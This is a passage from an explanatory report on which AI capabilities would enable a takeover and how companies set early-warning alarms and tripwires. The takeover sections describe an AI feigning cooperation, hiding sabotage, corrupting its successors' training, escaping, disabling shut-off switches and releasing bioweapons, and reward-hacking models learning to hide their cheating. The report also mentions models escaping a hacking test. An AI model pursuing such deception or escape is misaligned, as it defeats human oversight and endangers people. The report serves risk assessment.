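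Anthropic's own staff offer some support for this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes one researcher who told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". However, Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of computing power costs the same as the last. Anthropic can get more only by buying scarce chips or taking it away from training and customers. If the cost rose steeply, Anthropic would have added less computing power, and AI's share of the credit would be larger. Barlark reports that, in Tadepalli's calculations, this share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling.

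Dividing the credit this way may also be misleading, because Anthropic could not have tested the ideas without the extra computing power, and would have had less use for that power if AI had not produced more ideas. How long Anthropic can keep adding computing power matters more for the future of the feedback loop, since a better model can supply more research work almost immediately, while new data centres take much longer to build.

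Judgement could be a harder bottleneck to remove, since someone still has to choose which results to trust and which ideas to try on a large model. METR reports that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Trying many ideas can partly make up for poor judgement, and one researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works. But this uses more computing power, so it works less well as computing power gets scarcer. An AI system with better judgement would ease both the judgement and computing bottlenecks, because it would need fewer experiments to make the same progress.

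Some ideas also can't be tested cheaply. Davidson notes that certain methods may work only in very large models, in which case thousands of small experiments would not show that they work. Progress would then depend on how often a company could afford a large training run.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck to Anthropic accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't judge this forecast because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Past forecasts have been too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

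Todd's dates depend on the trend continuing through the parts of research that AI currently does worst. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. Davidson now considers early automation much more likely, but runaway acceleration only moderately more likely, because a shortage of computing power could still slow the feedback loop. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and doubts that society could cope with that.

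## Which capabilities would an AI takeover require?

To take control from humans, an AI system would probably have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it. It would also need a source of power, such as stolen computers, human supporters, new technology or robots. Accounts of takeover differ mainly on where that power would come from. How capable the system would need to be depends partly on how much control people have already handed over to AI.

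### Bostrom's six superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list of abilities useful for a takeover in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises six "superpowers" that would particularly help an AI trying to take over. The last column of the table below gives the closest ability to each that companies or researchers were testing by 2026.

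| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Closest tested ability |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | AI research |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Long-term planning |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Escaping, and stealing hardware, money and infrastructure | Hacking |
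| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Design of new weapons, in part |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Running a simulated business |

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of the world. Astra's attack on a hardened browser falls well short of this standard, because software makers can use similar models to find and fix flaws. An AI could even get better at hacking while its advantage over defenders shrank.

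The AI would not need all six superpowers at the start. Bostrom argued that one strong skill could produce others, so that an AI very good at AI research might build its own social skills. He described a takeover in four stages:

1. Researchers build an AI that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself.
2. The AI takes over most of this work, and its intelligence rises very quickly. It may develop any superpowers it still lacks.
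3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

By November 2026, AI was contributing heavily to its own improvement at Anthropic, but people still did important parts of the work. That is closer to the first stage than the second.

AI research is the most direct starting point, but there may be others. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader pointed out that an AI with exceptional social skills could get human researchers to improve it. An AI good at hacking or business could get the money to pay them.

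It is less clear that an AI researcher could teach itself to deal with people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this problem in a 2026 interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. An AI can try out a training method on a small model, but it can't practise a trade negotiation or a political career thousands of times. Greenblatt expects skills to carry over fairly well if developers train on a wide variety of tasks, and thinks trials lasting a few days would give some idea of whether this works. AI-run shops give some reason for doubt, because models that were good at programming still let customers talk them into bad deals.

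Greenblatt also argues that an AI might not need political skill, because it could transform the world if it were good enough at designing chips, factories and robots. Patel compares this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, which would matter more than being able to win over Parliament.

### Strategically superhuman agents

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on the risks from AI agents, treats strategy as the ability to watch. It defines a strategically superhuman agent as one that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. Among people, the necessary skills belong to outstanding chief executives, military officers and political leaders. They include at least:

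- predicting how the world will change, and especially what people and groups will do;
- persuading people, delegating work and building coalitions;
- planning and acquiring resources over several years, and changing the plan when circumstances change.

The essay claims that AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival until they are as good as humans at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards. It uses this milestone instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, because an AI could take over even if it lacked many human abilities. For example, an AI that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube can pay someone to do it.

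An AI could have most human abilities and still be a poor strategist. Lee (2024) suggested in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that engineering skill might come before strategic skill, which fits the record up to late 2026. Commenting on the essay, Seth Herd thought it possible but moderately unlikely that an early AI would bungle a takeover attempt and alert people to the danger.

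The computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that AI will become much better than people at long-term strategy. They argue that processing more information adds little beyond a certain point, because people with exceptional mental abilities don't seem to have a clear advantage as chief executives and political leaders. If an AI planned no better than humans, it would be just one of many power-seekers.

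We may not learn much about AI from this comparison, because even an exceptional person can't run thousands of copies of themselves. Thousands of copies of an AI could be dangerous even if none of them were a brilliant strategist. They might coordinate much more easily than human conspirators, who have to recruit people who may betray them. But it is uncertain whether the copies would stay loyal to a shared plan.

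### Early and late takeover

In a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt described several ways AI could take over. Some could happen while AI systems still had little physical power, and others only after people had built much of the economy or military around them. This table gives rough judgements about which abilities each scenario requires.

| Takeover story | Main abilities | What must already exist |
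|---|---|---|
| AI uses a company's computers without permission and corrupts the training of later models | AI research, hacking, avoiding detection | An AI company that relies heavily on AI staff |
| AI escapes, works with copies still inside the company, and disrupts the human response with cyberattacks | Hacking, planning, acquiring computers | Computers outside the company that it can use |
| AI builds its own industry, then kills most people with biological weapons | Planning, weapons design and production | Robots or loyal human workers |
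| People gradually give AI everything it needs | Appearing trustworthy, hiding sabotage | Wide use of AI in the economy and government |
| Robot armies suddenly seize power | Coordination, disabling shut-off switches | Large robot armies |

In 2025, Greenblatt thought gradual handover might be the most plausible of these scenarios. The AI would do useful work and make safety research look more successful than it was, while waiting to act against people. People might see new medicines and rapid industrial growth and conclude that everything had gone well. By the time the AI acted, it could control so much that resistance would be hopeless.

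A late takeover can therefore require less ability than an early one. An AI that had to defeat a modern army by hacking alone would need extraordinary skill, but one that already operated the army would mostly need to coordinate its copies and stop people from switching it off. Remote shut-off switches for such an AI are difficult to design because people's signals must always get through and the AI must be unable to block or tamper with them.

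Waiting would give an AI more resources, but it would also carry risks. Its developer might replace it with a model that had different goals, or researchers might find a way to detect its plans. Governments might also agree to slow AI development. An AI that expected any of these could have reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success.

### Where weapons come in

Bostrom's superpowers do not include helping a novice make a known weapon, although this was the first ability that companies took precautions against. The ability matters greatly for misuse because a malicious novice may lack only expertise, which a model can supply without planning anything or having goals of its own.

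Helping a stranger make a weapon would usually do little to help an AI take over. The stranger would have their own aims, and an attack could destroy the power stations and data centres the AI needs to run. Killing people also wouldn't necessarily give an AI control. An AI that caused a pandemic before it had robots or human helpers might soon have nobody to repair its computers.

Weapons do appear in takeover stories, but later and under the AI's control. In Greenblatt's story, AI uses biological weapons once it can maintain its own industry. It would have to produce and release the weapon as well as advise on it, so OpenAI's Critical level for biology, which covers AI-controlled laboratory work, is more relevant than its threshold for helping novices. However, an AI without robots might have to rely on unskilled recruits and coach them through the work, much as it would coach a malicious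 user.

Butterick (2026), a lawyer and programmer, argues in *Big AI to humanity* that science-fiction scenarios don't help people find realistic policies. Butterick discusses a newspaper article in which AIs hack their way out of containment and design a "supervirus", and finds the escape plausible because similar incidents have already happened. Greenblatt's story is also speculative, but it identifies something people could measure: how long AI-run industry could continue without human labour.

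### When a route opens

In a simple model linking takeover scenarios to the order in which capabilities arrive, a route to takeover becomes possible when AI systems gain the last capability it requires. Takeover becomes possible as soon as one route does. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* similarly holds that a scenario becomes possible once AI systems have the dangerous capabilities listed for it.

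Suppose there are only two routes, with these invented dates:

- Route A needs hacking, which arrives in month 0, and long-term planning, which arrives in month 12.
- Route B needs persuasion, which arrives in month 18, and the same long-term planning.

Route A opens in month 12, the later of 0 and 12, and route B opens in month 18. Takeover is therefore possible from month 12. In general:

date of possible takeover = min over routes (max over the abilities in each route)

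Both routes in this example need planning, so the formula simplifies to max(planning, min(hacking, persuasion)). The next table changes one invented date at a time.

| Change | Route A opens | Route B opens | Takeover possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| Hacking arrives in month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 12 |
| Hacking arrives in month 24 | Month 24 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
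| Persuasion arrives in month 0 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Planning arrives in month 6 | Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 6 |
| Planning arrives in month 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 |

Delaying hacking by six months does not delay takeover, because the AI would still lack planning. Delaying hacking by two years delays takeover only until route B opens. Delaying planning by a year delays takeover by a year, since both routes depend on it.

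The ability to do AI research can bring all the other dates forward. Suppose that in month 4 it doubles the pace at which the remaining abilities develop. Planning then arrives in month 8 instead of month 12, and persuasion in month 11 instead of month 18. Takeover becomes possible four months earlier, and the gap between the two routes falls from six months to three. This is a modest version of Bostrom's argument that the ability to self-improve could yield the other abilities.

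The model's result depends on its list of routes being complete. A third route that needed only AI research and robots, both available by month 9, would open before route A, and planning would no longer be required for every route. A gradual handover might be such a route, if people gave AI power for their own reasons and the AI only had to avoid alarming them.

The model also treats each ability as either present or absent, although some routes require much more of an ability than others. Stealing money from a poorly protected company takes less hacking skill than disabling a country's military. A human partner who is good at planning could also make a route possible earlier than the dates given for AI alone.

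### Ability is not power

Even an AI with every ability that a route to takeover requires might be unable to use them. *Superintelligence 8* reports a similar objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous physical power. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. An AI might be to a human as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain but no comparable gain in power.

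Some readers of the guide added that human power comes largely from shared knowledge built up over generations. This weakens Bostrom's comparison with other animals, but it is not very reassuring about AI, which gets much of that knowledge from its training data.

Whether an AI could take over also depends on how capable others are. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay arguing against AI doom, expects the chance of one AI or person seizing control to depend mostly on this relative capability. Other capable AI systems offer less protection if most of them are copies of the same model, because the copies might cooperate.

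One critic of *Not all capabilities will be created equal* pointed out that a small agent on a laptop, with hardly any money, would not mean that humanity had lost. The author replied that such an agent would not be strategically superhuman, because the term covers the resources needed to act as well as skill. This answers the objection but makes the milestone harder to test. An agent could reach it without a better model if someone gave the agent $10 billion and a large staff.

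Another critic suggested that people could stay ahead by using AI to improve their own strategy. The author agreed that this was possible in principle, but expected AI agents to be able to copy many of the improvements, such as a new method of coordinating people over the internet.

### Institutions and physical limits

Power usually takes time to acquire because people control what an AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that where mistakes can be dangerous, people adopt new technology decades after its invention. In a debate on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan said there was "no direct line" from improvements in AI capability to the effects that matter.

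Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated this position in November. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change. A model might discover a drug in days, for example, but patients would still have to wait for clinical trials. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers leading agents produced.

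Kapoor and colleagues discuss AI's effects in general, but their argument gives reasons to doubt a quick takeover. Strategy is open-ended work, and factories, armies and governments are slow to change. They call for reforming institutions and paying more attention to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience could block several routes to takeover at once. For example, a country that could keep its hospitals and power stations running through a large cyberattack would be harder to take over, whichever model launched the attack.

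Institutions can also respond to an AI before it gains control. Readers of *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that could only trade shares, but did so well enough to acquire much of the world's wealth. One argued that people would close the stock markets, or make buyers sign papers in person, rather than accept such dominance. That is plausible if the AI wins openly, but such measures would help less against one that worked through thousands of companies whose connection nobody noticed.

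Slow adoption of AI is a better defence against late takeover than against early takeover. It delays the building of things that a late takeover could use, such as a robot army. But an AI inside the company that developed it would not have to wait for hospitals or governments to adopt AI, because AI companies are among the first to rely heavily on their models. It could try to corrupt the training of its successors before the rest of society had changed much.

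Competition could also make institutions adopt AI faster. Greenblatt imagines the United States and China each building robot armies because the other is doing so. The two governments might also see AI systems cheat in increasingly serious ways and continue anyway. Patel finds this hard to accept and expects that society would stop and fix the problem after an incident in which AI killed a thousand people. Greenblatt agrees that such incidents could produce a strong response, but worries that companies would train away the visible behaviour without removing its cause.

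*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, objects that superintelligent AI may bring changes unlike those of earlier technologies. If such an AI could build and run its own factories, it would depend less on human organisations. The need for materials, energy and time would still slow it, even if institutions did not.

### The missing motive

A list of capabilities can't show how likely a takeover is, because an AI that had them all might never attempt one. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists an AI's ability to control the world as a separate premise from those about its goals. Two of the premises about goals are the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's intelligence does little to determine its final goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis, which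 holds that many different goals would give an AI reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

Greenblatt (2026) describes more specifically how a motive could develop. Training rewards a model for scoring well, and some models learn to cheat. Developers punish the cheating they find but accidentally reward the rest. Over time, models might learn to hide their cheating for longer and from closer inspection. A much more capable model that still cared mainly about its score might then take control of the company that assigns the score.

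Patel asked why an AI that wanted a high score would not simply change the score and stop. Greenblatt replied that the company would make this harder and train against it, which might favour models that pursue the same aim over a longer period. An AI that could take over easily might also do so to keep its options open. Patel still doubted that billions of AI systems from different companies would join one conspiracy. Greenblatt pointed out that models inherit traits from earlier models, and that a takeover that began by corrupting the next model's training might need only the relatively few AI systems doing that work.

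Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at about 35% to 40%, counting all routes. Patel ended the conversation more worried about destructive cheating but still not convinced that takeover was especially likely. Much of their disagreement is about what a model learns when its developers catch only some of its cheating. It could learn to be honest or to cheat only where the developers are unlikely to look.

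## Which capabilities give useful early warning, and how is an alarm set?

A good warning sign appears early enough for people to respond before the danger arrives. None of the capabilities that companies and researchers track is ideal. Most routes to an AI takeover require long-term planning, but researchers can measure only part of it. Automated AI research would bring many other dangers closer, but it may arrive too late to warn of them. Any alarm has to be set well below the dangerous level of capability, because models keep improving while people test them and build safeguards.

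### Five tests of a warning sign

A warning sign can be a different ability from the danger, as when skill at finding software flaws warns of attacks on power stations. It can also be a lower level of the same ability. Five tests help to judge it:

- Timing: the sign appears before the danger, with enough lead time (the time between the two) for people to respond.
- Coverage: most routes to the danger require the ability, so the danger seldom arrives without the sign.
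- Specificity: the sign seldom appears unless the danger follows.
- Measurement: people can test for it at a reasonable cost and trust the result.
- Response: someone has the power to act on it and knows something useful to do.

A warning sign that meets one criterion often fails another. The ability to write a working program comes early, and most dangers that involve computers require it, but nearly every useful model has it. A model caught copying itself out of its developer's servers would be a far more specific sign, but there might be no time left to respond. Coverage and specificity are also easy to confuse. A writing test would cover all forgers, since every forger can write, but it would not be specific to them because it would also flag everyone else who can write.

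The response to an alarm depends on institutions as well as technology. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' safety frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. With such wording, a company often has little obligation to act when an alarm is triggered.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will lead to a certain danger. A warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would show the sign. Of the 900 harmless models, 180 would show it too. The chance that a model with the sign is dangerous is therefore:

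80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%

Seeing the sign triples the developer's estimate of the chance of danger, but more than two-thirds of the alarms are false. If the sign is absent, the chance falls to 20 / (20 + 720), or just under 3%.

The next table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

| Chance of danger beforehand | Sign appears in dangerous cases | Sign appears in harmless cases | Chance of danger once the sign appears |
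|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 10% | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 4% |

When a danger is very unlikely, most alarms will be false even if the warning sign is fairly accurate. Catching almost every dangerous model makes an alarm only slightly more believable, and reducing false alarms helps much more.

Acting on an alarm that is probably false can still make sense. Suppose each dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, and safeguards would prevent all of it. Acting on all 260 alarms would prevent $800 billion of damage, which would be worthwhile if the safeguards cost less than about $3.1 billion per alarm. A developer could respond to weak evidence with cheap measures, such as more testing, and save expensive ones, such as a long delay, for stronger evidence.

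A second sign can supply that evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, seeing both raises the chance of danger from 10% to 64%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because AI models' abilities tend to rise together. A generally capable model may set off both a hacking alarm and a planning alarm, in which case the second adds little evidence.

### Canaries

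Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to find signs with good coverage. They named the signs after the birds that coal miners used to detect dangerous air. Their method has three steps:

1. Experts list milestones on the way to a particular event, such as AI matching people at most economically useful work.
2. The experts draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
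3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries.

Planning was a bottleneck of this kind in the simple takeover model, because both routes needed it.

The method depends on asking experts about what they know. Cremer and Whittlestone warn against asking machine-learning researchers to list the milestones towards human-level AI, which is outside their expertise. Researchers can say where the methods they use every day fall short, and psychologists can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers then turn these limitations into milestones.

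One example is election manipulation. The organisers would first ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. They might answer that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing. One possible canary is sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise emotions and opinions in text.

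Cremer and Whittlestone meant this only as an illustration, but later events show that a map covering only technical obstacles can correctly predict an ability and still give a false alarm about the harm. By 2025, AI models could hold long political conversations that changed people's opinions, so poor conversation was no longer much of a bottleneck. But the influence campaigns that OpenAI disrupted in 2026 still used AI largely for routine work, perhaps because it is hard to get voters' attention.

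Their other example uses interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science and neuroscience. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves and found three possible canaries for human-level AI:

- Breaking information into separate parts that a system can recombine, which might support grammar and mathematics.
- Flexible memory, which might let a system keep learning and revise old beliefs.
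- Reasoning about things it can't see directly, such as other people's intentions.

These abilities may have good coverage, but they are hard to measure. No single test shows when a system has acquired flexible memory, and current models arguably already have all three abilities to some degree.

Cremer and Whittlestone would rather monitor some canaries that give false alarms than miss an important one. This makes sense for the responses they have in mind, which include closer monitoring and public debate. The case for tolerating false alarms is weaker if each alarm would stop a company from releasing a product.

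They also acknowledge that their method could speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on next. Another risk is that later milestones could follow a canary almost immediately. They suggest that future maps estimate the time between milestones. Without these estimates, a map can show which abilities come first but not whether anyone would have time to prepare.

### Tripwires and limit evaluations

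Karnofsky started from the dangers and asked which abilities should trigger costly safeguards. He calls such an ability a tripwire, which is roughly what companies call a capability threshold. A good tripwire would have a plausible threat model, might be crossed fairly soon, and could lead to very large damage. He looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of more than $100 billion.

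He also wanted tripwires for dangers whose safeguards are hard to put in place. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as a danger seems possible. Hard safeguards include preventing a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model and making sure users can't trick it into helping them build a weapon.

A tripwire also has to be clear enough to test. Karnofsky proposes pairing each one with a limit evaluation, the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run within about a year. A model that passes might still be unable to cause the harm in the real world, but no practical test could show that, so he argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly.

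The table compares Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires with the closest evidence described in earlier sections.

| Tripwire | Demanding test | Closest evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a novice to make a chemical or biological weapon | AI guides amateurs through harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty | Active Site's trial, which used mid-2025 models and separate tasks |
| Helping state weapons programmes match top experts | AI helps less expert scientists do work that normally requires top experts | Anthropic's planning exercises, which had no laboratory work |
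| Raising a middling state's hacking to the level of the best | Its experts, or people like them, use AI to attack organisations that have agreed to take part | OpenAI's and Irregular's tests, mostly on individual programs |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | Specialists with early access to the AI find and exploit more flaws | OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | Experts use AI to beat the best known cost of changing a vote | The comparison of AI with canvassers, which measured donations, not votes |
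| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | AI does realistic research work, or overall progress clearly accelerates | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

The evidence on finding flaws comes closest to the test Karnofsky described. The evidence on weapons is much weaker, partly because laboratory trials take months and models improve in the meantime. Karnofsky's proposal for state weapons programmes has a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment. To find out how easily nuclear weapons could spread, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without classified information.

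Limit evaluations can also guide the design of cheaper tests. Testers look for a task that any model able to pass the limit evaluation should also manage, such as diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph. Karnofsky suggests finding such tasks by having a human expert advise beginners over a messaging service, then testing models on the beginners' questions. These tests are much better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it, because a dangerous model should pass them but many safe models may pass too.

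Karnofsky left some dangerous abilities off his list because another tripwire might warn of them. He saw the ability to do AI research as an early sign that AI could do research in other fields, such as robotics and surveillance. He also thought it would show whether AI models could work together on complicated projects that require creativity and responding to unexpected problems. Those skills would be useful to criminals and to an AI with aims of its own. He therefore thought it might make sense to prioritize tests of AI research ability even if AI research could never create a feedback loop.

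Later evidence supports this argument best for technical work. AIs that are better at programming have also tended to be better at hacking and at running computer experiments. But judging by the AI-run shops, technical progress may be a poor guide to an AI's skill in business or politics.

Karnofsky also suggested that an AI much more persuasive than the best professionals could be a warning of a still more extreme ability to persuade. That ability might let an AI talk employees into bypassing company security, or manipulate large numbers of users. He was unsure whether such an ability could exist.

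AI has since raised more money than professional canvassers in text conversations. If that counts as crossing the persuasion tripwire, the warning has come without clear evidence of the extreme ability it was meant to precede. That ability might still emerge, or there might be a limit to how persuasive AI can become. A company could investigate by testing whether a model can persuade its staff to break a security rule in a way that does no harm. The staff would consent to such tests in general but wouldn't be told when one would happen.

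### How Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds

A model can improve a lot between tests, so a developer sets the alert threshold low enough that a model scoring below it on one test should not reach the critical level before the next.

In its first version of this system, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in methods. It also aimed to test them after every three months of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

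At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold increase in effective compute takes about ten months. If the pace of progress doubled, it would take about five. A schedule based on effective compute therefore speeds up with AI progress, unlike one based on the calendar.

Google now ties its full assessments to releases and repeats them for a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the original case for its safety. An alert can be based on expert judgement as well as test scores. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and makes a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. Google can also test more often or adjust the threshold if models are improving too fast for the existing margin.

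Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert level for hacking. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* is dated 9 May 2025. About nine months later, in February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was still between the alert level and the critical level. The alert may give Google plenty of time to prepare, or it may be set too low. Nobody can tell which until a model reaches the critical level.

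Tests can also be too easy or too hard to track a model's progress. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in Google's older hacking test, but completed none of the 13 in its newer test from start to finish. The older test was almost too easy to show further improvement, and the newer one was too hard to show partial progress. Google could tell that the model had passed the alert threshold, but could tell little from these scores about how quickly it was approaching the critical level. Tests of intermediate difficulty would help measure that.

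Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, described in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, was the first model to set off the company's alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level for these weapons, but later concluded that it had not. In September, Google changed its method to focus more on expected real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology tests.

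Google kept its weapons safeguards as a precaution. The new method may well be more accurate, but a reader who saw only the alerts could have mistaken the change in method for a drop in ability.

### How early must the alarm sound?

An alarm has to allow for the time between tests and the time needed to put safeguards in place. The following calculation uses METR's time horizon and makes these assumptions:

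- The danger starts at a time horizon of 160 hours, or four 40-hour working weeks. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the true one.
- The developer tests its best model every three months and gets the results immediately.
- Safeguards take four months to put in place after the alarm.
- Time horizons double at a constant rate, and the tests measure them accurately.

In the worst case, the developer's best model passes the alarm level the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and then needs four more months for safeguards. The alarm level must therefore be the time horizon that models reach seven months before the danger:

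alarm level = danger level / 2^((time between tests + time for safeguards) / doubling time)

With METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, models go through 7 / 3.6 ≈ 1.94 doublings in those seven months, about a 3.85-fold increase, so the alarm must be set at 160 / 3.85, or about 42 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, there is only one doubling, so the alarm can be set at 80 hours.

| Months between tests | Months for safeguards | Doubling time in months | Alarm level |
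|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 80 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 42 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 1.8 | 11 hours |
| 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 61 hours |
| 3 | 0 | 3.6 | 90 hours |
| 3 | 12 | 3.6 | 9 hours |

Shortening testing by a month raises the alarm level as much as shortening the preparation of safeguards by a month. Preparing safeguards in advance can therefore be as useful as finding an earlier warning sign. It also reduces false alarms, because a developer that can wait until 90 hours will restrict fewer harmless models than one that must act at 42 hours.

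At the recent rate of growth, the best public models would go from 27 hours in November 2026 to 42 hours in a little over two months and 160 hours in about nine months. Companies' unreleased models may be further ahead, so a developer should apply the alarm to its best internal model.

Even the 42-hour alarm could come too late because of measurement error. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. METR's estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3, so a developer allowing for that error would divide 42 by 2.3 and set the alarm at about 18 hours, a level public models had already passed.

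The calculation is mainly useful for showing how quickly an alarm level becomes outdated. A developer that set its alarm at 80 hours when the doubling time was seven months would have to lower it by almost half once the doubling time fell to 3.6 months. The calculation doesn't show that a catastrophe is nine months away. If the danger starts at 1,600 hours, every alarm level in the table is ten times as high. An AI could also be very good at METR's mostly technical tasks without being able to outmanoeuvre people.

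### Comparing six possible signs

The next table gives rough judgements of how well six capabilities would warn of an approaching AI takeover. Some of them are also dangerous in themselves, and might be better or worse signs of something else.

| Capability | Timing | Coverage | Specificity | Measurement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | Good: companies took precautions in 2025 | Poor: few routes need advice for novices | Poor: it draws on ordinary scientific knowledge | Medium: questions are easy to score, laboratory trials are slow | Good: filters, restricted access, DNA screening |
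| Hacking | Good: it was advanced by 2026 | Medium: useful for escape and theft, less so for gradual handover | Poor: defenders need the same skill | Good: an attack works or fails | Medium: people can fix flaws, but restricting models hurts defenders |
| Persuasion | Uncertain: extreme persuasion may never arrive | Medium: an AI without robots needs human help | Uncertain: AI already persuades well in short chats | Medium: short chats are easy to test, long relationships are not | Poor: experts disagree about what to do |
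| Long-term planning | Good: it has improved gradually | Good: almost every route needs some | Poor: ordinary businesses want it too | Medium: good for software, poor for strategy | Medium: developers can limit unsupervised work |
| Self-replication | Good: models could do much of it in simple tests by 2025 | Medium: needed for escape, not for takeover from inside | Poor: it uses routine computing skills | Good for separate steps, medium for the whole process | Good: stronger security and identity checks |
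| AI research | Disputed: it may come too late | Medium: not always necessary, but brings other abilities forward | Medium: faster progress makes most dangers more likely | Medium: the overall pace is hard to measure | Medium: developers can slow down, but competition discourages it |

Helping people make weapons was the first AI capability that led companies to take precautions, but it is a poor warning sign of AI takeover. It has been useful mainly as a rehearsal, because companies had to build filters and decide who should have access to their models. How well it warns of terrorism also depends on conditions outside AI. Karnofsky points out that strict controls on important materials and services, such as DNA synthesis, might keep the danger low even if models became excellent advisers.

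Hacking is easier to measure, but people disagree about how much risk it poses. Karnofsky thought that skill at finding and exploiting software flaws did not clearly pose a major risk by itself, since software makers might be its main users. But a few good exploits can do great harm. The 2017 NotPetya attack relied largely on two hacking tools and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage.

Even when a hacking alarm is reliable, companies have to weigh what defenders would lose before acting on it, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, pointed out in a February 2026 report. Hacking tests can also show how a model behaves. OpenAI's models escaped from one in July 2026, which is a much more specific sign of trouble than a high score.

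A persuasion alarm is harder to act on. Karnofsky warns that if AI companies ban political persuasion, the people who benefit most may be those willing to break the rules or steal a model. If companies allow it, people with enough money or computing power could use those resources to gain political influence. He thinks wide access might sometimes be the better choice. Google expects harm from manipulation to develop fairly slowly, which is a reason for less urgency, but this may not apply to a model that needs to manipulate only a few employees.

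Long-term planning has the best coverage as a warning sign, because even an AI that people had gradually put in charge of factories or armies would need to hide its aims and coordinate its copies. The sign is weaker in another way, since an AI able to run a company for a year would be very useful and most users would want it for ordinary work. Barak and Edelman, who doubt that AI will greatly surpass people at long-term strategy, would expect this alarm to give many false warnings. Developers could respond to it by limiting how long such models work unsupervised and what they can access, rather than banning them.

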